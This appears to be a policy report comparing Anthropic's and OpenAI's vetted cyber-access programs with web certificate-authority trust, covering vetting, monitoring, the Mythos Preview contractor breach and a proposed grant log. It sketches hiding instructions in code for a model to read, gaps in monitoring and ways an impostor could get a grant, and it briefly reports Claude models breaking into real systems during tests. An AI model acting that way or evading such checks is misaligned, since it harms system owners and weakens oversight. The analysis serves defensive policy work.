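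An October version of the program's help page listed reasons Anthropic might turn an organization away, including a main business other than defense, the risk that someone could divert the capability, and the risk that a government could compel access to it. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

In the Claude Console, where companies manage their use of the model through Anthropic's programming interface (API), an administrator attaches a grant to a workspace, a separate area with its own users. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, an organization that exceeds its cap on users loses access in every assigned workspace until it is back under the limit. Administrators count toward the cap, and for the two higher tiers an organization can add only people on the team it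 named in its application.

This gives Anthropic a count of the people with access, whereas Symantec never had a count of its partners' certificates. But one person can direct many AI agents at once, so a cap of 25 limits how many people could leak or abuse the access much more than it limits how much they could do with it.

### Keys that last a week

Software usually accesses a model with an API key, a long password sent with each request. Anyone who copies the key can use it. Defense Access requires organizations to replace their keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most, about as long as Let's Encrypt's shortest-lived certificates.

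From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow static or long-lived keys. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through its organization's login system and receives a temporary credential. Staff will also need phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, such as a physical security key, which won't work on a fake login page.

The rules for the higher tiers are less clear. The help page lists seven-day API key replacement among the controls for Red Team and Specialized Access, but its Console instructions require these organizations to turn API keys off. The stricter rule probably applies in the Console, since a workspace stays inactive until it meets the requirements there.

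### Who vouches for an applicant

Anthropic can confirm some of its requirements with its own software. For others it relies on an outside body, or on the applicant.

| What Anthropic needs to know | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Who the applicant is | Photo ID for a person; legal name, address and registration number for an organization |
| How many people use a higher tier | Its own count |
| Whether API keys expire or are off | Its own software, in the Console |
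| Whether an in-house red team belongs to a company with a serious security program | An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a SOC 2 Type II report, the annual report or a paid bug bounty program |
| Whether a testing firm is established | Accreditation from a body such as CREST, full membership of FIRST, or a role in or recent credit from the CVE system |
| Whether the in-house testers are skilled | Personal certifications, public research or a redacted test report |
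| Whether devices, networks and staff are secure | The applicant's attestation |
| Whether each test has permission | The applicant's confirmation |

CREST accredits security testing firms. FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, is an international association. CVE is the public catalog of known software flaws. Its entries credit the people who find the flaws, and the CVE program authorizes some organizations to number new ones.

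Anthropic therefore relies on the testing firm to behave, and partly on CREST or FIRST to have judged the firm well. Root programs rely on auditors in the same way, with some of the same weaknesses. Accounting firms write both SOC 2 reports and WebTrust audits, so the doubts about accountants as judges of security apply to both. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers the part of the business that the company chose to submit, which may not include the red team. CrossCert's auditor missed two of CrossCert's five intermediates for a similar reason.

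The proofs also differ a lot in strength. A testing firm needs only one of them, so a recent CVE credit counts as much as an accreditation. The credit shows that someone at the firm is skilled, but skill isn't the main worry, because a skilled tester with a careless employer could do damage. It gives no evidence about how the firm guards its accounts or whether it stays within the limits its clients set, so I would not accept it alone.

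Anthropic avoids one mistake Symantec made with its partners' audit letters. It asks for links to sources it can check independently, such as a public registry or the certifier's own page. The name on the evidence must match the applicant's, and Anthropic usually doesn't accept a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile.

None of these bodies confirms that a particular test has permission. In-house and government red teams must confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. Anthropic's list for testing firms does not include this requirement, although a firm presumably takes on the duty when it accepts the program's terms. The strongest evidence may come from small firms without accreditation, which have to supply a redacted contract, a test report or a client reference from the past year. A client reference is the only item on the list from someone whose systems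 the firm has tested.

Organizations attest to the controls that would keep out an intruder or a rogue employee, including background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic may well learn that an attestation is false only after an incident. CNNIC also gave Mozilla an attestation about its intermediate certificates, and broke it ten months later.

### Monitoring, and who is exempt

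A root program sees a certificate authority's work only afterwards, through the certificates in the logs. An AI developer runs the model, so it can record every request an approved organization makes, along with the model's output.

Anthropic keeps this data for 30 days for its most capable models. Automated systems search it for signs of misuse, and a small group of staff may read conversations that the systems flag. A tamper-proof log records each human review. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives two reasons for keeping the data. An attacker can spread a job over many sessions and accounts so that no single request looks dangerous, and a stolen login is hard to spot without a record of normal behavior to compare it with.

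The CVP requires data retention, but organizations with an exemption from retention for Claude Fable or Mythos can use the program internally without it, on every model it covers. Anthropic has been giving eligible customers these exemptions since September, as a stopgap while it builds a replacement. For now, some approved organizations therefore have weaker safeguards on the model and leave no record for Anthropic to search. By Anthropic's own argument, that makes a slow attack through one of their accounts much harder to detect.

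The replacement is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). The customer keeps the activity data in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys, and Anthropic's automated systems search it there. These systems alert the customer's security team to suspicious patterns, and no Anthropic employee has to look at the data. According to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*, OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

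EFS should work well against a thief who has stolen a bank's login, because the bank wants to know. It is much weaker if the organization itself is misusing its access. The alert would go to the people responsible, and the announcement describes no duty to report back to Anthropic. CAs found few of their own incidents, even though they had a duty to report them. Customers have good reason to want this arrangement, since the law often limits who may read legal files or medical safety reports. As a compromise, Anthropic could let customers do the review but require them to report the outcome of each serious alert.

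### Three ways to serve customers

A grant covers security work on the organization's own code and systems. To use the model for anyone else, the organization needs a separate approval for each service or product, and a company officer has to sign off on it. Anthropic sorts these uses by how close the customer gets to the model:

- In a managed service, the organization's staff use the model on a customer's behalf. The customer receives finished work that the staff have reviewed, such as a list of flaws. Anthropic accepts applications.
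- In a constrained product, the customer uses software built on the model but can't give the model instructions or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for Defense Access only and requires data retention.
- An unconstrained product is anything else, such as a chat tool in which customers write their own prompts. Anthropic does not allow these yet.

Constrained products were also still closed in early October, so the rules are loosening. An organization that serves customers without approval breaks the program's terms and can lose its grant.

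Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that direct access is the riskiest case because the user can try to steer the model toward harm. A user who can only receive a patch or a security alert can do much less. For example, a customer using a tool that suggests patches has no way to ask for an exploit.

An unconstrained product would pass on the model's whole capability with only a contract to limit its use, much like the intermediate certificate that CNNIC gave to MCS. A constrained product is closer to an intermediate certificate with a name constraint. But browsers enforce a name constraint, while most of the enforcement in a constrained product depends on the skill of the company that built it. Anthropic and its partners also monitor whether the model stays within its task. A customer who submits code for scanning still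 controls what the model reads and could hide instructions in it. Because the customer never sees the raw output, the attack would have to extract its result through the patch or the alert, which is harder but perhaps not impossible.

Managed services leave a different gap. The October version of the help page described them as work on systems the customer owns or operates. The service firm has to verify this, but Anthropic's published rules don't include a method. The firm is like a CA checking who controls a domain name without the CA/Browser Forum's list of permitted methods. Anthropic could borrow the simplest of those methods and have the firm ask the customer to place a code on the system before a test begins.

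### Cloud and third-party platforms

Many companies buy Claude through a cloud provider or inside another company's software, but they still apply to Anthropic for a grant. Amazon, Google and Microsoft don't choose who gets one. The applicant creates an Anthropic account and runs a command that proves it administers the cloud account, and Anthropic then applies the grant to that cloud account. On one Google service, the customer must also turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and region it uses.

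Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running many companies' models, was the exception because it did not support the CVP's default requirement that Anthropic staff be able to review flagged activity. Anthropic therefore limited the program on Bedrock to organizations with a data retention exemption, and plans to admit those that use EFS once it is available. The effect is a little perverse, because the limit admitted only customers whose activity Anthropic would not be reviewing anyway. Still, Anthropic held back access where a platform lacked a control, even though Amazon is a very large partner.

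Software built on Claude, such as coding tools, can offer Defense and Red Team Access but not Specialized Access. Tech Dev Notes, a site that archives software documentation, has a June 2026 copy of the rules for Cursor, a code editor. Under those rules, Cursor passed on the application and displayed the result, but the agreement was between the customer and Anthropic, and Cursor took on no obligations under it. Cursor didn't vet anyone, so its role was safer than that of the resellers Comodo trusted to check domain names.

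Anthropic approved each organization, but the organization then chose in Cursor's settings which of its people could turn the safeguards off. Anyone who broke into those settings could have added a person without applying to Anthropic. An outside company can be a way in even when it doesn't decide who gets access. In April 2026, for example, someone reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor.

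### OpenAI's Daybreak

In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a program that checked identities automatically. In April it added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Moon's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (2026) reported that by August the program had two tiers and was part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products.

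| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Checking flaws and patches, malware analysis, incident response | Advanced authorized security tests, controlled research into flaws |
| Who may apply | Individuals aged 18 or over, and organizations | Organizations |
| Models with reduced refusals | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models | Those, plus GPT-6 Astra, the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models and the specialized Cyber models |

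OpenAI mentions no caps on users. It limits its tiers mainly by model, so Blue does not loosen the safeguards on the newest models. GPT-6 Cyber, the strongest specialized model, requires additional approval even within Red. Some boundaries are looser than the table suggests. An employee with only Blue can get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and two GPT-6.1 models if the employer also has Red, so the employee's access depends partly on a grant the employer obtained for other staff.

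OpenAI uses Persona, an identity verification company, to check organizations that apply. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that Persona emails the contact named on the form and confirms that the business is real, and OpenAI then decides whether the business is suitable. Persona is the closest equivalent in either program to a registration authority (RA), but its role is narrower than CrossCert's was because it can't grant access.

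Red organizations must make their staff log in through the company's single sign-on system, so an employee who leaves loses this access along with the rest of their company access. By default, GPT-6 Cyber also accepts API requests only from network addresses on an approved list, which makes a stolen key useless from most other places. Anthropic's seven-day limit instead reduces how long a thief can use a key. OpenAI also checks individuals' identities and whether they use extra account security and hardware keys.

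Approval takes effect only after an administrator turns Daybreak on for particular people or projects. In OpenAI's Codex app, each user must also turn it on. Customers who use OpenAI's models through Amazon Bedrock also need OpenAI's approval.

### The terms OpenAI imposes

The fullest statement of an approved organization's duties is the Participant Addendum that OpenAI attached to its application form in August 2026, when the form still had its old name. The organization warrants that its application is true and must tell OpenAI in writing if anything material in it changes. Failing to do so is a material breach. Only the organization's own staff who need the access may use it. The organization may not share its credentials, and it needs OpenAI's written consent to share or sell what they give access to.

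It must also notify OpenAI immediately if it knows of, or reasonably suspects, unauthorized use. DigiNotar knew of its breach for six weeks before browser makers did, so this is an important duty. But the report goes privately to OpenAI, while a CA's incident reports are public.

OpenAI may take any action it considers necessary, "in its sole discretion", to protect its services or business. It can suspend or end access without a refund, or demand more documents first. Anthropic also reserves sole discretion to narrow or withdraw access, though it ties this to activity that violates its policies. Google uses the phrase "in its sole discretion" about the list of CAs that Chrome trusts.

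The indemnity has no close equivalent in the browser makers' rules. If someone uses an approved organization's credentials in breach of the addendum, and a third party then wins damages from OpenAI, the organization must pay the damages and reasonable legal fees, without the usual limits on a customer's liability. Government bodies are exempt where the law forbids them to agree to this. The clause gives a company a strong financial reason to guard its credentials, which attestation alone does not. However, it protects OpenAI and gives nothing directly to the owner of a hacked system, who would still have to bring a claim and might never learn that an AI model was involved.

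Extra terms prohibit government users from using the access for offensive operations and allow contractors to use it only for the approved government work.

In its November form, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI acknowledges that its checks will not prevent all misuse. It still bars resale, embedding and any use by third parties under Trusted Access. OpenAI also warns that a purchase does not guarantee approval. The warning matters because a developer earns money from the organizations it approves and so has a reason to be lenient, whereas root programs don't sell anything to CAs.

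Companies in OpenAI's partner program can serve customers through products with the model built in or through managed services in which their trained staff operate it. ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program* reported in June that in both cases the partner keeps direct access to the model and its customers get the results. Anthropic's constrained products and managed services closely match these, and they also let customers use the model's capabilities without direct access to it.

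### A proposal for tiers by type of defender

Researchers had suggested something like these programs a year earlier. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), by Ee, Covino, Labrador and colleagues, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed "differential access", in which developers shape who gets AI cyber capabilities so that defenders benefit more than attackers. It described three approaches, with stricter ones for more dangerous capabilities: promote access, manage access, and deny by default. Even under deny by default, the paper argued, some defenders should get the capability early so they can prepare for when attackers have it too.

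A developer would choose among defenders by their role and by how mature their security is. Project Glasswing followed this approach closely by giving a few organizations that protect critical software a head start. The current tiers depart from it because Anthropic first considers what work a team does, so a power company normally gets Defense Access while a small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access.

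Sorting by work fits the risk better, because the danger comes from what the model will do for a user, and most defenders never need a working exploit. It works less well for poorer defenders, such as a hospital or a volunteer software project, which may be important and badly protected but unable to meet the requirements for anything above the lowest tier. Managed services and constrained products matter more to them than the tiers, because a well-protected company can hold the access and pass on the patches. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, which is closer to promoting access than to managing it.

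### Counterparts on the web

| On the web | In the AI programs | Where the comparison breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Root program | Anthropic or OpenAI | The developer also verifies applicants and sells to them |
| CA | Approved organization, above all one that serves customers | It produces no signed record that an outsider could inspect |
| RA | Persona, for OpenAI | It checks who the applicant is, not what the applicant may attack |
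| Unlimited intermediate certificate | Unconstrained product | Anthropic does not allow these yet |
| Name constraint | Constrained product | The product's maker does most of the enforcing |
| WebTrust or ETSI auditor | ISO certifiers, SOC 2 auditors, CREST, FIRST | None of them tests compliance with the program's own rules |
| Browser | The developer's servers | They see every request, and nobody runs an outdated copy |
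| Baseline Requirements | None | Each developer writes its own rules |
| Certificate Transparency | None | Grants are not public |
| CAA record | None | A system's owner cannot tell developers whom it has authorized |
| None | The US government's part in Specialized Access | Root programs make their own decisions |

Mozilla could judge Entrust from the same public reports that Google had read. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, have no shared rules, and neither company's published rules provide for telling the other why an organization lost its access. A firm that one company removes could therefore apply to the other with the same accreditation and a record that looks clean.

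The system's owner has the least protection of anyone in the table. A website owner can use CAA records to declare which authorities may issue certificates for its domain, and can check the public logs for certificates it didn't request. A hospital has no way to declare which testing firms may attack its network, and it can find out that an approved organization has been using a model against it only by detecting the attack.

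## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: restricted access reached through a contractor

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave access only to organizations it had chosen, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A handful of people outside those organizations reportedly began using it the same day. They got in through a contractor that worked on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic learned of this roughly two weeks later from someone outside the company.

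The chosen organizations belonged to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Nothing published so far suggests that any of them gave the group access.

### What Bloomberg reported

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) broke the story on April 21, based on documents Bloomberg had seen and one person who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the users met in a private Discord channel for people who collect information about unreleased AI models, and they gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The screenshots and demonstration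 are good evidence that the users had access, but weaker evidence for the rest of the story.

The group reportedly used leaked information to work out where to find the model, then got in with the login of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors.

The group had used Mythos regularly since April 7, but not for cybersecurity. The Next Web attributes this to curiosity, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the users avoided offensive tasks to escape notice. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

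In its first statement, quoted in Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment. The statement did not confirm the access. The company added that it had no sign of activity beyond the vendor or of any effect on its own systems.

### What Anthropic said in August

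Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress update from May 22, reports more than ten thousand serious software flaws found with the model and does not mention the unauthorized access. The company's August 14 Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose, gives a fuller account of the access.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarizes the account of the incident in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labeling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and had used models outside their assigned work. The route was open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The security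 blog rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that the flaw was in a data collection platform and that the traffic did not go through the API that ordinary customers use.

This is almost certainly the incident Bloomberg described. The model, the month and the type of vendor match, and Bloomberg's story ran exactly two weeks after the April 7 launch. But the accounts differ on how the users got access. Bloomberg described one contractor's login, shared with people from an online forum, while Anthropic described several contractors and a stolen key. Anthropic could examine the systems involved, so its account of the method is probably better. Bloomberg had contact with the users and may know more about who they were.

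The end date is also slightly unclear. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on April 23 that the group still had access, but attributed this to Bloomberg's reporting from two days earlier. If the tip was Bloomberg's request for comment, Anthropic had probably shut the group out before the April 23 article appeared.

### What remains unknown

Anthropic reported that nobody took the model's weights (the files that make up the model), reached customer data or breached its core networks. Those are the company's own assets, but a model like Mythos is mainly a danger to other people's systems. The public evidence about harm to those systems is the group's own account, relayed by an unnamed source.

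Some indirect evidence supports this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports no malicious hacking with Mythos. But it presents selected cases, and Anthropic could easily miss a user who asked Mythos for one working exploit and then used it elsewhere.

It is also unclear how many people used the key or whether anyone else found the same route. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random Discord group had gotten in, China already had too. That may be true, but Lindner's only evidence was the ease of the break-in. Lindner had also expected a leak because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. That worry is reasonable, but the April incident was not that kind of leak, so it doesn't show how well or badly approved organizations guard their access.

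### Fifty chosen organizations and fifty thousand contract workers

The same Risk Report disclosed a larger failure on the same platforms, where people hired through outside vendors help train Anthropic's models by talking to them and rating their answers. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that only a small number of vendors help Anthropic with model development. The platforms still gave about 50,000 people access to Anthropic's models, though presumably few of them could reach Mythos Preview.

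From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic, about 133 million exchanges. The vendors vetted the workers, and Anthropic now says many vendors could not have kept out even fairly unsophisticated threat actors. The Risk Report says such a person could probably have been hired, for example as a red-teamer, whose job is to try to provoke dangerous answers.

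A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the filters and the record of what they would have caught, so no flagged conversation reached a reviewer. DigiNotar's loss of records was worse because the intruder had deleted the only copy. Anthropic still had the conversations and had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search them all again.

That search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and The Next Web reports that they found no clearly concerning misuse.

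Staff read about one in twelve of the red-teaming transcripts. This is a little odd, because if a red-teaming job was the most likely way in for someone with bad intentions, those transcripts were the best place to hide. Anthropic's stronger argument is that help with a weapon would take long, repeated conversations, and most of these were short. It still concluded that there are now more likely to be similar failures it does not know about.

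For two weeks, people Anthropic had not vetted could therefore reach Mythos Preview on a platform where the biology filters were off. Anthropic had left these platforms out of its previous Risk Report, in February, and has since raised that report's estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low". It had chosen carefully which customers should have the model, but its list of Glasswing partners did not cover the people helping to build it.

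### What Anthropic changed

Closing the flaw took a day, but the broader changes are harder to connect to the incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, does not mention the April access. It describes a company-wide security drive that began in early April, before Bloomberg's story. Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

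It does admit that the drive overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, after a setup mistake in an outside company's test environment left the models connected to the internet. In this case models misbehaved rather than people, but the failure was again in a partner's environment.

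Anthropic has since asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to practices such as checking before each test that the environment is sealed and watching the model's actions as they happen. Most of the practices are meant to contain a model and would do little about a vendor's employee who takes a key, which was the problem in April. Anthropic says it is preparing similar practices for partners with access to Mythos 5, the successor model.

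### Compared with the failures on the web

| Case | Where trust was passed on | Who noticed | How long it took | What showed the scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comodo, March 2011 | To a reseller that checked domain names | Comodo | Hours | Comodo's own orders: nine certificates |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Nowhere; the intruder broke into the CA itself | DigiNotar in part, then a Gmail user in Iran | 73 days from break-in to revocation of the Google certificate | Damaged logs, with 198 of 531 certificates never matched |
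| TURKTRUST, 2011–2012 | To a customer, by mistake | Google, through Chrome | 16 months | No record at the CA of what the customer signed |
| CrossCert, 2017 | To a partner that checked buyers | An outside researcher | About six months or less for most of the certificates | Public logs and Symantec's records: 127 certificates |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | To data-labeling vendors | Someone outside Anthropic | About two weeks | Anthropic's internal records, which it has not published |

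CrossCert is the closest match for how trust was passed on. Like Symantec, Anthropic gave outside firms real access for a practical reason, since it needed a lot of people, and let those firms decide whom to hire. The important difference is that CrossCert's job was to approve certificate buyers, so its carelessness led directly to bad certificates. Anthropic's vendors did not approve anyone for elevated access, but they happened to have a path to a restricted model.

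Outsiders also discovered most of the certificate authority failures, but usually by examining certificates, whereas the Mythos users were discovered because someone talked. The public cannot see who is using a restricted model, so a more discreet group might have kept its access for longer, at least until Anthropic's own monitoring detected it. The monitoring apparently missed these users for two weeks, perhaps because they avoided hacking.

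Once Anthropic knew, it ended the access in 90 minutes by refusing the key on its own servers. Browser makers couldn't move nearly that fast in 2011, because Mozilla and Microsoft had to send updates to millions of computers to stop them from trusting DigiNotar's certificates.

The public learned more slowly. Almost four months passed between Bloomberg's story and the Risk Report, which covers the incident in a few paragraphs and does not say how many users or requests were involved. Anthropic wrote its account voluntarily, and outsiders could not press it on the details as they can with a CA's public incident reports. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can now demand an outside audit of the Risk Reports, but it had not done so by mid-August.

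### Stolen keys and resold access

The Discord group apparently wanted Mythos for its own use, but others get around a developer's checks to make money. A proxy service holds accounts with an AI developer and forwards its customers' requests through them for a fee. It may open the accounts under false names or use stolen keys. The developer sees an account that passed its checks but cannot directly see who is using it. The customers may be people the developer would turn away, or companies that want to train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation.

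Anthropic's September report on misuse describes how criminals obtain keys. One French-speaking criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside. The criminal was one of several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. In several break-ins, members of this loose network also took a victim's AI keys from its business software suppliers. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. Until Anthropic investigated, those requests would have looked like the owner's.

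Access again came through a supplier, so the victim could have lost the key even if it had guarded its own systems perfectly.

Only one misuse case in Anthropic's September report, a case of illicit distillation, involved Fable or Mythos, the company's strongest models. Fable is on general sale, so that case may not have involved restricted access. The report therefore doesn't show that anyone has resold elevated access.

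An approved organization could still easily resell access by setting up one login as a relay for dozens of strangers. Anthropic's cap on users would count that login as one person, and a photo ID check at the application stage would have confirmed a real employee. OpenAI's terms forbid resale, but a contract only helps once somebody has noticed the breach. The most likely sign of resale is the traffic, because dozens of strangers with different targets don't work like one team testing its own network. Anthropic can look for that pattern in the activity data it keeps, but not for the approved organizations it has exempted from data retention.

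## Could a log of elevated grants work?

Before public logs, nobody could list every certificate for a website, because about a hundred CAs signed certificates independently. An AI developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI approves its own grants, so it already has a complete list. A log of grants would therefore be worth building only if outsiders could read it and notice mistakes that the developer can't see.

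A log would help outsiders notice a grant that someone obtained in another organization's name, but it would do almost nothing about an approved organization that misuses its own grant. It could provide most of its benefit without publishing names, which weakens the most obvious objection, that a list of members would help attackers choose targets.

### Who would read it

A log would most help an organization whose name an impostor has used. Anthropic sent its September approval email to the person who had applied, and the email identified the grant by an account number, not by the company's legal name. If that person had been an impostor, the real company would not have heard about the grant. The developer couldn't find the mistake in its own records, because they would show a normal approval, and only the company would know that it had never applied.

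Large companies could also use a log to find out which grants their own staff have obtained. Each Anthropic account needs its own application, and the applicant only has to be an owner or administrator of that account. A company officer has to sign off only when the company wants to serve customers. An employee could therefore open an account and get Defense Access for it without telling the security team. During the DigiNotar crisis, Dutch officials had to ask each agency which certificates it held, and a large company might have the same trouble tracking down its grants.

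Customers of security firms have a smaller interest in a log. Firms advertise their acceptance into Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program (CVP), but a customer can't confirm the claim, see which tier the firm holds or learn that the grant has ended.

Another AI developer could use a log to see that a new applicant had recently lost a grant elsewhere. The entry could leave out the reason, which might be in dispute, and still prompt the developer to ask about it.

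The US government already sees many grants, since it reviews Specialized Access applications with Anthropic. In June, OpenAI went further and offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved, according to the Associated Press (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default. Other governments probably know much less about the approved organizations on their own territory, so they would learn more from a log.

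The public would gain little from the names of the organizations. A hospital under attack can't tell from a list of 2,000 names which organization, if any, is responsible. Totals would be more useful, such as how many organizations are allowed to use a model to write working exploits, how many qualified on weak evidence, and how many are exempt from data retention.

### What developers and governments publish now

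OpenAI has published the most about its grants. In April it named 17 organizations in its program, about half of them banks and other financial firms, and said it had also given GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US and British government institutes that test AI models. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports 2,000 "approved organizations and workspaces" by September. One organization can have several workspaces, and the figure doesn't separate Daybreak Blue from Daybreak Red, so it gives little indication of how many organizations have the more dangerous kind of access.

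Anthropic named its launch partners for Project Glasswing. In June it added 150 organizations from 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), but it declined to name the new ones. Quartz (2026) noted that Rubrik, a data management company, had said it was in the group, and sources named Rubrik and Netskope, a cloud security company, to CyberScoop. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has "no official public roster", according to a member's post, *Secure.com Joins Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program*.

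The US government has been more secretive than either company. In June it cleared more than 100 companies and institutions for Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Its framework for reviewing new models gives "trusted partners" early access. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that it was unclear who would qualify and that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. It was still unpublished in October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

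The framework requires detailed logs of who uses a model while the government reviews it. This is encouraging because it means officials accept that someone should record access to the strongest models, though they plan to keep the records private.

### What an entry would contain

If Alder Security, an invented British testing firm, received Red Team Access, the developer would add an entry like the one below to the log. Anthropic already collects most of this information when an organization applies.

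| Field | Example | What a reader could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | Alder Security Ltd, its company registration number and its official domain | A grant the firm never requested |
| Tier | Red Team Access | A higher tier than the firm applied for |
| Platform | Claude on AWS, one linked account | A cloud account that isn't the firm's |
| Kind of use | Internal only | A firm selling a service it has no approval for |
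| Evidence | CREST accreditation | A strong tier granted on weak evidence |
| Start and expiry | December 1, 2026, to March 1, 2027 | An approval that nobody has reviewed for a long time |
| Changes | Second AWS account added December 9 | Access that grew after the review |

The developer would record a change as a new entry and leave the old one in place. A log that recorded only first approvals would miss later changes, and access can grow a lot without a new application. Anthropic, for example, lets an approved organization link up to ten AWS accounts or Google Cloud projects and add more later. SECOM's mistake was also a change to something Google had already reviewed.

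The log should leave out the names of individual testers, their clients and the systems they test, because these details would help an attacker without helping a company spot a false grant.

### Who would run it

If the developer ran the log alone, it could quietly remove an embarrassing entry. To prevent that, independent cosigners like those planned for Merkle Tree Certificates could check and sign each new version of the log. A national cybersecurity agency and an accreditation body such as CREST would be reasonable cosigners. A rival developer in that role would have the strongest motive to complain about a removed entry.

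If each entry took up one kilobyte, 2,000 entries would fit in two megabytes, so every cosigner could keep a full copy of the log and compare it with the next day's, without any Merkle proofs. A log a hundred times larger would still fit on a phone.

Watching the log is harder than running it. Cloudflare missed Fina's certificates for 18 months, although all of them were in public logs, and a twelve-person testing firm won't check a log every day. The developer should therefore alert the organization named in each new entry, using contact details from an official register or the accreditation body. It shouldn't use the details on the application form, because an impostor would have supplied their own. Accreditation bodies could also run software that flags new entries for their members.

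### Refusing requests without an entry

The developer's servers could require a log entry for elevated access, much as browsers enforce Certificate Transparency. When Alder's account sends a request, the server looks for an entry that carries the cosigners' signatures, names that account and tier, and has not expired. If it finds one, it relaxes the safety blocks for that tier. Otherwise the request gets the same safeguards as everyone else's. The server could store the signed entry after the first check, so an outage at the log would delay new grants without cutting off existing users.

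The rule would stop an intruder who broke into the developer's systems and added an account to its internal list of grants. It would also stop an employee from giving a friend access as a favor, or at least force the employee to leave a public trace. But it would protect only the access routes it covered. The people who reached Mythos Preview in April came through a contractor's platform and held no grant.

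The rule would not bind the developer. Chrome can reject a CA's unlogged certificate because Google, not the CA, controls Chrome. Anthropic controls both the grants and the servers, so it could skip its own check without any outsider seeing. Cloud providers are the best available substitute for an outside check like Chrome's. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already offer Claude to their own customers, and each could refuse to pass on elevated access for an account with no entry in the log. They have some reason to do this, because an attack that runs through their platform is partly their problem, but they also earn money from the traffic.

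### An impostor with a cloud account

Suppose a criminal applies for Red Team Access while posing as Alder Security. The criminal opens a Claude Console account with an email address at a domain that looks like Alder's, creates an AWS account, and runs a command to link the two. The command proves that the criminal controls the AWS account, but not that the account belongs to Alder.

The criminal must give Alder's legal name, address and registration number, all of which are in the public company register. The criminal must also provide a photo ID, which takes a real person or a good forgery, but an ID doesn't show where someone works. The criminal sends a link to Alder's CREST listing as evidence of skill. Anthropic prefers links to public sources because they are hard to fake, but anyone can link to Alder's listing, and the name will match. The criminal then attests to the security controls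 and accepts the terms.

Anthropic might well catch this, since it probably makes checks it doesn't describe publicly. Its instructions ask organizations to apply from their own email domain "if applicable", and a careful reviewer would look more closely at an unfamiliar domain. But if the reviewer missed it, the approval email would go to the criminal, and nothing afterward would correct the mistake.

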